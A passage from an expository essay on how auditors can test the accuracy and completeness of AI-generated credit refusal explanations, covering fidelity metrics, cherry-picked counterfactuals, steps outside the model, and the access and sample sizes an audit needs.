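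The result also depends on the size of the change. In the risk task, replacing the first-named factor with a strongly contrasting one gave an average necessity score of 0.71, but replacing it with another expression of the same risk gave 0.31. Small changes can therefore make an accurate reason look false. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common explanation tools fail to reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

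### Records that no applicant could have

Some fields in credit data are correlated, and some are calculated from others. If an applicant owes $8,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit, she is using 85% of her limit. An auditor who changes that figure to 30% but leaves the balance and the limit alone has created a record that no applicant could have. A machine-learning model's training data would not have included such a record, so its score may mean little. Changing one field without changing others correlated with it causes a milder form of the same problem. FinRegLab attributes the small effects in its rescoring test partly to changing one input at a time when, among real borrowers, related inputs would have changed too.

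Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace the balance, the limit and the card use as a group. In their simulation, the model was about as accurate on records that mixed a refused applicant with an approved one as on the refused applicants themselves. Its typical error on the mixed records was 0.24 to 0.27 units of log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default). Sudjianto and Burakov did not check for implausible combinations across groups, such as a very short credit history with a large old loan.

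A dishonest operator can also exploit unrealistic records. Pratama and Tseng cite earlier research in which developers fooled SHAP and LIME by exploiting the artificial records they generate. A lender's system could detect such records and score them on innocuous factors while scoring real applicants on something else. Tests that use only altered records could miss this, which is a good reason to include real cases.

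### Agreement on similar cases

Some explanations are simple models meant to imitate the system for cases close to one applicant's. To test one, the auditor collects similar cases, uses the explanation to predict the system's output for each, and counts how many predictions are right. For the applicant in the example, the explanation might start at 560 and add 40 for low card use, 20 for a long history and 40 for a clean payment record. It gives the exact score for all three profiles that differ from hers in one input. Across all eight profiles, it predicts seven decisions correctly but wrongly predicts a refusal for (1, 1, 0), because it omits the 30 extra points for combining low card use with a long history. A lender that reports 100% agreement may have tested only profiles very close to the applicant's.

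FinRegLab ran a related test on real borrowers. For each refused applicant, it looked for others who were nearly identical on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would have refused them too. If those inputs explain the refusal, few of the similar applicants should be approved. On the complex models, 4% were approved when the four inputs were those with the largest adverse SHAP shares, compared with 28% when they were selected using LIME and 33% when they were picked at random. The differences are much clearer than in the rescoring test because real applicants who match on the named inputs tend to match on correlated inputs too.

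But that also lets false reasons through. Suppose people who moved recently usually have short credit histories. If an applicant's notice names "short time at address," most of the applicant's neighbors will have short histories, and the system will refuse most of them because of those histories, even if it never reads time at address. Changing only the time at address would expose the false reason, because the score would not change. The two tests have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to run both.

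High agreement with the system's output may also fail to show which of two explanations is accurate, because explanations that give different reasons can predict that output equally well. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) describes two methods that ranked the inputs differently, with a similarity of only 0.68, yet received almost the same fidelity scores.

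### Systems whose reasons are known

An auditor can check the operator's explanation tool against a known right answer by running it on a model simple enough to work out by hand. The tests above don't make this comparison, because for most real systems nobody knows the right answer. In the three-input example, only card use differs between the applicant and the reference (1, 0, 1), so a tool that names credit history is wrong under any criterion.

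A tool can pass on the practice model and fail on the real one. When FinRegLab applied LIME to a logistic regression with 44 inputs, changing the inputs named in its explanations always had more effect than changing random ones. On the complex models, that was true only 56% of the time. A practice model should therefore have joint effects and correlated inputs like those of the system under audit.

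Sudjianto and Burakov used a different kind of known truth, a formula they wrote for the risk of default. In each of five runs, they generated 300,000 credit records from the formula and trained a model on part of them. They then worked out the leading reason for 400 refused applicants per run, once with the model and once with the formula, using the same comparison applicants both times. The reasons differed for the 7% of applicants mentioned earlier, although the model ranked people by risk almost as well as the formula. Given one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier in 86.3% to 86.9% of pairs, compared with 86.5% to 87.0% for the formula.

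The differing reasons accurately described what the trained model had done, even though its estimate of the risk was wrong, because the researchers calculated the shares exactly.

### True to the model and true to the world

An explanation can accurately report how a system used a factor even if that factor doesn't predict default. One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had held credit for more than 24 years, yet the length of her credit history counted against her. They designed their risk formula to treat newer files as less risky when card use is high, and the comparison group had much shorter histories. A notice naming "length of credit history" would have seemed absurd to her but been accurate. Auditors who reject reasons because they seem implausible will therefore sometimes reject accurate ones.

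Sudjianto and Burakov measure the other property by calculating how much a factor changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. If otherwise similar applicants default 10% of the time, and adding this applicant's card data raises the figure to 20%, the odds are 2.25 times as high. The evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, which is 0.81. Among the refused applicants, card debt accounted for 0.42 units of the average score gap but supplied only 0.19 units of new evidence, because late payments and credit inquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress.

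Regulation B requires a notice to describe the model accurately, which causes a problem when one input already contains another. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the loan grade ranked second in influence among seventeen inputs, and a record of past default ranked sixteenth. But the grade is an internal rating that reflects the applicant's credit bureau history. As they point out, a notice that omits past defaults could be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision. An auditor can catch this only by also asking how the operator produced the inputs.

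### When the tests contradict each other

In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues examined why tests of accuracy disagree and what to do about it. Their paper is conceptual, uses no dataset or trained model, and does not report how often the tests disagree. They rewrote eight published criteria as three choices each: which altered records to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results.

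Infidelity and faithfulness correlation measure how well the shares predict changes in the score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual change. An explanation does well on comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve and the prediction gap on important features if disturbing the named factors moves the score. It does well on sufficiency and insertion if the named factors are enough to keep the score high, and on the prediction gap on unimportant features if disturbing everything else changes the score little. The prediction gap on important features counts changes in either direction, so a notice would get credit for naming a factor that had helped the applicant.

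The researchers built a model with four factors to prove that the criteria can contradict each other. It gives one case a score of 20, and removing the factors one at a time lowers that score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers compared three explanations, each of which ranks a different pair of factors highest.

| Top two factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when only these two remain (lower is better) | Loss when these two are removed (higher is better) |
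|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion favors a different explanation. The first explanation correctly predicts the effect of every single change, but keeping only its top two factors leaves just 1 of the 20 points. The model behaves normally, since adding a factor never lowers its score.

The example proves that such reversals are possible, and other studies give some idea of how common they are. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two tests to explanations that four language models gave for their answers to commonsense questions. The tests gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations on average, with a range of 36% to 54% across the models. FinRegLab's credit results also contain a reversal. For the logistic regression, the SHAP tools did better on the neighbor test, with 8% of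 neighbors approved against 18% for LIME. LIME did better on the rescoring test, where its inputs lowered the predicted chance of default by 12 points on average, against 5 for SHAP.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things. A list of factors can mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and requiring accuracy does not settle which. They recommend that evaluators state their criterion and justify it by the explanation's form, purpose and governing rules. For adverse action notices, this approach leads to the preference, described earlier, for a reference near the approval line. It leaves open how to rank factors that act jointly, which response to reward and how to combine the results, so the paper does not yet give auditors of notices a complete test.

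Others would rely on several tests at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises against treating any single metric as authoritative, and asks evaluators to use diverse ones and report where they disagree. A further possibility is to test the tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a metric F as

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

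This is the probability that F ranks explanation u above explanation v when u is more faithful, but it is hard to know which one is. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study compared faithful explanations with random ones, and a metric that can distinguish those may still not show which of two plausible notices is more faithful.

An auditor can follow both the advice to justify one criterion and the advice to report several, provided that the auditor chooses the criteria before seeing the results. An operator that picks its criterion afterwards can usually find one that its notices pass. In the three-input example, the auditor can call "recent missed payment" false under any criterion. "Short history" lowered the applicant's score but did not decide the outcome, and whether that makes it a principal reason depends on the lender's reference.

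### Checking written text against its numbers

When a language model writes the explanation, the auditor has to compare the text with the figures behind it. Pratama and Tseng, whose study appeared in August 2026, define three checks that a program can run on every narrative before it goes out:

- Membership: every factor that the text names must be among those supplied to the language model.
- Direction: the text must have each factor raising or lowering the risk as the attribution does.
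- Coverage: the text must mention the supplied factor with the largest share.

They applied the checks to the single case mentioned earlier, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan made the largest contribution, at +0.33, almost three times the next largest. They instructed the language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, to explain the four main factors in two or three sentences.

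The explanation was fluent but failed all three checks. It gave the applicant's age, income, home ownership and venture plans as reasons against the loan, but stated the correct direction of effect only for home ownership. Age was in the borrower's profile but was not one of the four supplied factors. The explanation also omitted the size of the loan, which was the obvious problem because it equaled the applicant's full annual income. An applicant who believed the explanation might have tried to raise their income, although requesting a smaller loan was more likely to help.

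Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model followed common beliefs about credit, such as that business ventures are risky, when these conflicted with the figures, but they did not test this. Their precautions were all on the input side: they restricted the list of factors, told the model to translate the figures without drawing its own inferences, and used a setting that gives the same text every time. That setting made the error repeatable but no less likely. They recommend running the checks on each text and sending a fixed template if the text fails.

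A narrative can pass all three checks and still be false, because the checks compare it only with the attribution, which may misdescribe the credit model. The direction of a factor's effect also has to come from the individual case. In this model, the income attribution had its more common sign for only 53 of 100 applicants, so a standard sentence about income would be wrong almost half the time. One audited failure doesn't show how often narratives fail, so Pratama and Tseng propose running the three checks on several hundred narratives to measure the failure rate.

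## Testing whether an explanation leaves something out

The car-loan applicant lost 45 points for late payments, 20 for card balances and 15 for the age of her car. Suppose her notice lists "late payments" and "age of automobile". Both reasons are accurate, because both factors lowered her score. If she trades in the car and applies again, she will score 605 and the lender will refuse her again. She also needs to lower her card balances, which would bring her to 625, but the notice does not mention them.

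Here the lender left out a factor that mattered. An operator can also give a true explanation that its own selection rule ranked below another. Or it can describe the model correctly but omit a step outside the model, such as a faulty data match, a fixed rule, a threshold or a loan officer's override. An auditor needs a different test for each omission.

### Unnamed factors that change the decision

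To find an omitted factor, the auditor can extend the sufficiency test by keeping the named factors fixed and looking for any change in the others that reverses the decision. In the three-input example, the applicant scores 600 and needs 640. If her notice names only her short credit history, the auditor can show that it omits card use by lowering that input and finding that she is approved.

If changing a factor that the explanation doesn't name reverses the decision, this proves that the factor mattered, but finding no reversal proves much less. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that scores each job application twice, the second time after neutralizing fields that may stand in for a protected characteristic. In every case the tool flags, the second score reverses the decision, but the tool misses any stand-in that nobody listed.

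Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, go through the inputs systematically. For each input j, they calculate the share of feasible changes that would get the applicant approved:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here x is the applicant's record, f is the decision, and A_j(x) is the set of feasible changes to input j, along with any other changes they require. For example, an applicant whose credit history grows by two years also gets two years older. In one case from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the four inputs with the largest SHAP scores included age and card use, and no feasible change to any of the four would have led to approval. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have, but neither was among the four.

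They repeated the comparison for every refused applicant in three public lending datasets. The last column below shows how many applicants a single change could have helped but whose four SHAP reasons included no useful change.

| Dataset | Model | Refused applicants whom one change could help | Of all refused: one change could help, but no listed factor offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit lines) | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 18.3% |
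| HELOC | Boosted trees | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| German Credit | Boosted trees | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 19.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Boosted trees | 76.0% | 19.3% |

The German Credit figures are so high partly because applicants could change only 9 of the 36 inputs in that version of the data. These lists may still be lawful, since a principal reason can be something the applicant cannot change. Cheon and colleagues exclude changes to fixed traits because they want to help applicants get approved. An auditor looking for omissions should include those changes, because if changing only an applicant's sex reverses a refusal, that is probably the most important thing the notice could have left out.

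The auditor also has to search the whole range of each input, in both directions. One applicant in the study was using 99% of her card limits. The model would have approved her at 66%, or below about 50%, but not at 55%. It would have approved another applicant, whose monthly income was 4,100, only if that income had been at least 581 lower. Cheon and colleagues tried 500 random changes per input. If 1% of the possible changes would reverse a decision, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

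Changing one input at a time misses joint effects. With logistic regression on HELOC, 36.8% of refused applicants could get approved only by changing two or more inputs together. There are usually too many combinations to try one by one, but for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, a logic solver can settle the question exactly. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, translate the trees into formulas and ask the solver whether these conditions can all hold at once:

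$$X\cup\{G\}\cup\{\neg D\}$$

X fixes the named factors at the applicant's values, G is the model, and ¬D is the opposite decision. Any solution the solver finds gives values of the unnamed factors that reverse the decision. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the named factors guarantee the decision whatever the others are. To build a list that passes, Chagas and colleagues start with the whole record and check the factors one by one, dropping any that the guarantee does not need.

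A list that passes can still omit something important. Suppose an applicant does badly on all three inputs of the example and scores 560. High card use alone guarantees her refusal, because she could score at most 620 with it. A short history and a recent missed payment together also guarantee it, because lower card use alone would raise her score only to 600. Either list passes, and which one the method produces depends on the order in which it drops factors. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for counterfactuals, where sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous and are generally intractable to find.

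### Explanations that the operator's own rule ranked higher

A counterfactual search often produces several true explanations, and the operator shows the applicant only one. Hinns and colleagues define when that choice counts as cherry-picking. They start from the models and explanation methods that the operator uses, and count each random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) as a separate model or method. Running every method on every model gives the full set of candidate explanations for an applicant.

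The operator's utility function, such as "prefer fewer changes", ranks the candidate explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if another candidate ranks above it.

In the example, a 30-year-old woman has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender prefers the explanation that changes the fewest inputs, and it breaks ties by candidate number.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Rank |
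|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 |

If the lender shows her candidate 3, it truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age, but it withholds the top-ranked explanation, which involves her gender. A careless lender can cherry-pick too, because the definition does not depend on motive. Whether the lender has cherry-picked depends on the ranking rule, since candidate 3 ranks first under the scaled distance mentioned earlier. The auditor therefore needs to know which rule the lender adopted before seeing the candidates.

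An auditor can test this by regenerating all the candidates, ranking them by the stated rule and checking whether the explanation the applicant received comes first. One higher-ranked candidate is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every candidate.

How much of this testing an auditor can do depends on access. With full procedural access, the operator states its models, methods, ranking rule and seeds, and shares its code, so the auditor can rerun everything. With partial access, the auditor has to estimate whatever is missing, such as the model or the seeds. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as when several refused applicants pool their letters. Even full access covers only what the operator has stated, so a successful rerun does not show that the operator considered no other runs.

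Hinns and colleagues tested these limits on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They generated counterfactuals with the random-search method in DiCE, an open-source tool. This method replaces one input with a value from another record, then two inputs, and so on, until a change reverses the prediction. The simulated operator preferred explanations that did not involve sex, relationship or marital status.

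With full access and ten seeds per case, the auditor's success depended on the stated rule. When the rule was to minimize distance, the auditor could tell from the first ten test cases that some explanations were not the top-ranked ones. When the rule was to minimize the number of changed inputs, the auditor found no problems in the first ten cases but found problems in 8 of the first 100. If 8% of an operator's cases are detectable, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of containing none of them, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

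The researchers then tested whether selection can be detected from average quality scores, which an auditor might use when the seeds are missing. They varied the model's seed 50 times and the search's seed 50 times, and ran each setting both with all inputs open to change and with the sensitive inputs excluded, for a total of 200 runs. Each run was averaged over the same 500 test cases. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted one, so the selected explanations looked better by this measure. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first answer that works, and a narrower search sometimes finds one that changes fewer inputs.

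Selection often affected distance, plausibility and the number of changes less than ordinary variation between seeds did. The search's seed mattered more than the model's, and switching to another version of DiCE mattered more than either seed or the restriction. An auditor therefore can't infer selection from one set of mediocre scores, or honesty from one set of good scores. These results come from one dataset, one type of model and one family of search tools. I expect selection to be easier to detect with an exact search, which would remove the variation between search seeds.

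An auditor who sees only the explanations has practically no hope of detecting an omission, because almost any explanation could have come from some model and explanation method. The exception is when the operator has named a simple type of model. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear model of income and gender, but it advises refused women to earn more and refused men to earn less. In a linear model, extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction, so the lender's advice and its description of the model cannot both be true.

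### Steps outside the model

The applicant who scores 600 may have been refused because of information the model never processed. Suppose the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy and has matched another person's bankruptcy to her file. Her notice lists "high card use", which accurately explains the model's score and passes every test so far. She pays down her cards and reaches 640, but is refused again because of the bankruptcy.

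The auditor looks for omissions by tracing the whole path from application to decision and asking at each step whether a different result would have changed the outcome.

| Step | Records to obtain | What the notice may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Data match | The identifiers compared and the record returned | The use of another person's data |
| Fixed rule | The rules in force that day and those that applied | An automatic refusal |
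| Threshold | The score and the dated history of the cutoff | A recent rise in the cutoff |
| Human review | The file the officer saw and any change to the outcome | The officer's own reason |

The auditor should also run altered applications through the full system. With lower card use, the model approves this applicant but the full system still refuses her, so something else is blocking the loan.

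According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretations of Regulation B, an American lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that factor. If a lender uses both a score and human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. When an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the notice must give factors that the officer reviewed, even if the score used them too. If her score falls in a gray band and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. An auditor can check part of this by comparing each score with the cutoff. For example, "high card use" is the wrong reason if the applicant passed the scoring stage and the officer never looked at her card use.

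Thresholds are harder to check. If the lender raised its cutoff from 600 to 640 last week, an applicant refused with a score of 620 would have got the loan a fortnight ago with the same record. But when a refusal is based on a score, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, so a lawful notice can leave out the new cutoff. An auditor can find the change only in the dated records.

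An ordinary log may not contain enough for such a trace. *Brain API* (2026), which is about software that controls what AI agents may do, compares a standard log of approvals and rejections with a fuller decision record. Of six questions an auditor might ask, an average of two could be answered from the log and all six from the fuller record. The log lacked the alternatives, the choice made among them and the information needed to derive the decision again. The paper's own system produced the fuller record, so the perfect score is to be expected, but similar gaps would also stop an auditor of credit decisions. No log is enough for a trace if a loan officer relied on information that nobody recorded, such as a phone call.

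### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues recommend giving operators fewer explanations to select from, because selection is hard to detect afterwards. Before producing any explanation, the operator should fix and record the model version, the explanation method and its settings, the random seed, the ranking rule and the tie-break. It should also fix the length of the search as a number of evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. Each applicant then has one correct explanation under the procedure, and an auditor with access can reproduce it.

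The tie-break matters in the loan example because candidates 2, 3 and 4 all change three inputs. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that a preference order over sets of factors can make the explanation unique. Frequent ties are also a sign that the ranking rule is too coarse.

The record has to be made in advance because one written afterwards shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. *Tacet* (2026), a paper about statistical software, argues for registering an analysis beforehand for the same reason, and notes that people also select favorable results in good faith. Choosing the model raises the same problem. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an auditor can identify selection among similarly accurate models only if the developer registered its search plan in advance.

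An operator can commit to a procedure without publishing its model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender issues a cryptographic commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but prevents the lender from changing them unnoticed. The lender also commits to a random number, and the applicant sends one of her own. The sum of the two numbers determines the random choices in LIME, so neither side controls them. With each explanation, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that the lender ran the stated calculation on the committed model.

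For small neural networks on three public datasets, two of them about credit, a proof that standard LIME ran correctly took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that first searches for the nearest point with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so these times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take for a large lender's model. The proof does not show that LIME's explanation is accurate. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not protect against a model trained to give harmless-looking explanations.

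Because a procedure fixed in advance can still be a bad one, Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standard procedures for each sector, covering ranking rules, methods and types of model. For high-stakes decisions such as credit, that seems better than letting each lender register its own.

### Short notices and what "complete" can mean

Operators can object that a notice has to be short. A model may use hundreds of inputs, and Barocas and colleagues accept that an explanation suggesting changes to all of them would overwhelm people. They describe short explanations as deliberately withholding factors. Short explanations also benefit the operator by protecting trade secrets and making the model harder to game. A large and varied set of explanations could eventually reveal the model.

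Under Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a principal reason. The CFPB comment says that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful", but it sets no maximum, so if five factors each account for a fifth of the gap, I think the notice has to list all five. It is harder to decide which reasons count as principal, because neither the statute nor the regulation defines the term precisely.

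A workable standard of completeness is that the notice gives every principal reason and the operator measures what is left. The operator would set the cutoff for a principal reason in advance, for example as a minimum share of the gap. The remainder is the unnamed part of everything that counted against the applicant:

$$r=1-\frac{\sum_{k\in L}\phi_k}{\sum_{k:\,\phi_k>0}\phi_k}$$

L is the list of named adverse factors, and φₖ is the number of points the applicant lost on factor k. The notice that lists late payments and the age of the car covers 60 of the 80 points the car-loan applicant lost, so r is 25%. The remainder, like the shares, depends on the reference applicant. In the three-input example, a notice that lists only card use leaves 39% unexplained if the reference is the best possible applicant, and nothing unexplained if it is (1, 0, 1).

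A share of points does not show whether the unnamed factors could have changed the decision, so the auditor should test that too. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on 200 cases per dataset. On German Credit, changing any one of the top three factors from SHAP or LIME produced less than half of the counterfactuals requested, and often less than 30%. Changing only the factors outside the top three produced almost all of them. Although this compares changing 17 inputs with changing one, it still shows that a list of three can leave out enough to reverse nearly any decision. On data from the lending company LendingClub, where loan grade dominates the other inputs, changing LIME's top factor alone almost always produced at least one counterfactual.

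An auditor can also test the length of the list. Watson and colleagues calculated how far the top factors suffice for a decision as the list grows from one factor to nine. An auditor could use such a calculation to see whether a fifth reason would add much. The operator can keep these measurements in the case file without lengthening the notice. In the car-loan case, all three adverse factors fit within the customary four reasons, so the lender could not say it left out the card balances to keep the list short.

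## What access an auditor needs, and how to confirm which system was audited

To test how lower card use would affect an applicant's score, an auditor needs a way to run an altered record through the lender's system. The auditor must also know that this is the system that refused her. The lender controls both how much access the auditor gets and which system it applies to, so it can severely limit access to the system that refused her or give extensive access to a different one.

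### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Collected notices | Decisions, stated reasons and personal data from a group of people | Whether the reasons contradict the records or each other |
| Chosen queries | The system's answer to any record the auditor submits | Whether changing a factor changes the score or the decision |
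| Full model | The code and weights, and the program that produces the reasons | Exactly how the system used each factor |
| Model, training data and logs | Also the past cases, the dated versions and a record of each decision | Which version decided, what happened outside the model, and where the model's rules came from |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, the ability to query the system with inputs they choose, because developers can build many different models from the same training data, training procedure or architecture. An auditor who sees only these materials learns how the operator built the system, but not how it treats an applicant.

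Information about a system's training procedure and architecture can help an auditor decide what to test. Around 2017, Facebook ranked its News Feed partly by a formula that gave reactions such as an angry face five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or drop that choice. A description of the architecture can show that an application passes through a sorting step, a score and a threshold, which helps the auditor find steps that a notice omits.

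Some black-box access is too limited for testing explanations. In the three-input example, a longer credit history would raise the applicant's score from 600 to 620, but the lender would still refuse her. An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals can't tell "short history" from a factor the system ignores, so the auditor needs to see scores. The auditor also needs to query the program that produces the reasons, because a score doesn't show which reference applicant or ranking rule the lender used.

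With the full model, the auditor can recompute the shares exactly. For some types of model, the auditor can also prove that no unnamed factor could have reversed the decision, which isn't possible with only a sample of queries. For a dispute about one notice, the logs are usually more useful than the training data, because they show which record the system scored and which rules applied that day.

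At any of these levels, an auditor can have too little data to support a conclusion. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other public health coverage. They measured disparities between racial groups, which is easier than checking explanations, but small samples still misled the auditor. When Black defendants were truly disadvantaged by 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed white defendants at a disadvantage instead, as did 25% of samples of 500. Removing unimportant inputs did little harm, but an auditor who queried the model without one important input could reach the wrong conclusion. The risk is particularly relevant when people pool their notices, because they rarely know every field that the lender scored.

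Auditors who cannot query a system sometimes train a copy of it. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did this in 2023 with the family allowance fund's fraud-detection algorithm and tested the copy on invented profiles. In the reoffending simulation, auditors who had to train a copy needed about 160% more data to come close to the full audit's results.

A copy is even less suitable for checking explanations, because it can match every decision the lender made and still give the wrong reasons. The simple points table described earlier and the three-input model make the same decisions, but they deduct different numbers of points from this applicant relative to the best applicant. The table deducts 50 for card use and 30 for history, while the model deducts 55 and 35.

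### How many notices an audit would need

Suppose a consumer group has no access to the lender's system but collects many applicants' notices and data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a group would need. They treat an explanation as a region of similar people and a simple rule that should match the system's decisions inside that region. If the explanation is "we refuse applicants with high card use", the region is everyone with high card use and the rule is "refuse".

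The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule is wrong:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

Here f is the system, E is the method that produces the explanations, and μ is the population. For person x, R is the region and g is the rule. If a rule gives everyone in the region the same decision, the local loss is one minus the probability in the sufficiency test described earlier. If all eight profiles in the three-input example are equally common, this loss is zero for the rule about high card use and 25% for the rule "we refuse applicants with a short history".

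The auditor then chooses a tolerance γ and measures how many people received an explanation that is at least that bad. This is the explainability loss:

$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\bigr]$$

If γ is 10% and 30 of every 1,000 explanations are wrong for at least a tenth of their region, the explainability loss is 3%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

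To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people from its region, so the size of the region matters. The locality λ is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. It is one half for the two rules above. The lower bound on the data, Theorem 4.1, concerns an auditor who sees n randomly drawn people with their decisions and explanations. For any auditing method, there is a system and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third whenever

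$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\eta\,\lambda^{1-c_1\eta}}$$

The auditor accepts a relative error of ε₁ in the tolerance γ and an error of ε₂ in the explainability loss. The larger of these errors is η, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When the errors are small, the exponent of λ is close to 1, so halving the smallest region roughly doubles the number of cases needed. The hard part of the proof was ruling out a shortcut in which the auditor combines rough estimates from many regions that each contain too few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed systems for which a handful of people per region gives no information about which system is running.

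Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound. The auditor splits the cases in two and uses the second half to check the explanations given to the first. This works with at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\epsilon_2^{-2}+\lambda^{-1}(\gamma\,\epsilon_1)^{-2}\right)$$

cases, where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is for checking enough explanations, and the second is for finding enough people in each region.

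The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as the explanation involves more inputs. If a region covers half the population on each of 20 independent inputs, it contains 0.5²⁰ of the population, or about one person in a million. The consumer group would need about 105 million decisions to find 100 comparable cases. This figure illustrates how quickly the need for data grows, but the constants in the proof guarantee failure only for much smaller samples. With five inputs, the region contains one person in 32, and the group would need only 3,200 decisions. Even 100 comparable cases give only a rough estimate of the local loss, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points when the true value is 25%.

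An operator can't always avoid the problem by using larger regions, because a simple rule may then stop matching the system. The paper proves this for an artificial population spread over three nested spheres, where the system treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear rule for a person on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. A later theoretical paper, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), supports the negative result for rules that give everyone in a region the same decision.

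Shapley values fall outside this framework because they come with no region and no rule, so the theorems don't apply to reason codes calculated from them. Those codes are still no easier to audit from notices. "High card use" makes no definite prediction about the next applicant, so other people's decisions can hardly contradict it. An explanation that does have a rule can pass the test and still misdescribe how the system decides. As in the test on similar cases described earlier, a rule about recent moves could match the system's decisions closely even if the system never reads the address field.

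Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model. This conclusion goes further than their theorems. Under their upper bound, a group can succeed when the regions are large, and they accept that explanations can be auditable when the data has few inputs. But for a model with hundreds of inputs, I see no realistic way for a consumer group to check most explanations by pooling notices.

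### What chosen queries make possible

An auditor who can query the system doesn't have to wait for comparable applicants. The auditor can make up records inside the region and submit them, which replaces 105 million decisions with 100 queries. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give the standard bound for such a check:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\tau-\tau|\ge\Delta\bigr)\le 2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}$$

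Here τ is the true share of the region where the rule holds, and τ̂ is the share among n queries. With 185 queries, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. The records must follow the real distribution of people in the region, so the auditor also needs some population data.

*XAudit* is mainly about using explanations to audit a model. The auditor checks whether the model is sensitive to a given input, such as sex, meaning that changing only that input would change how the model treats at least one person. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of people who differ only in that input. If 1% of all such pairs would reveal a difference in treatment, testing 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

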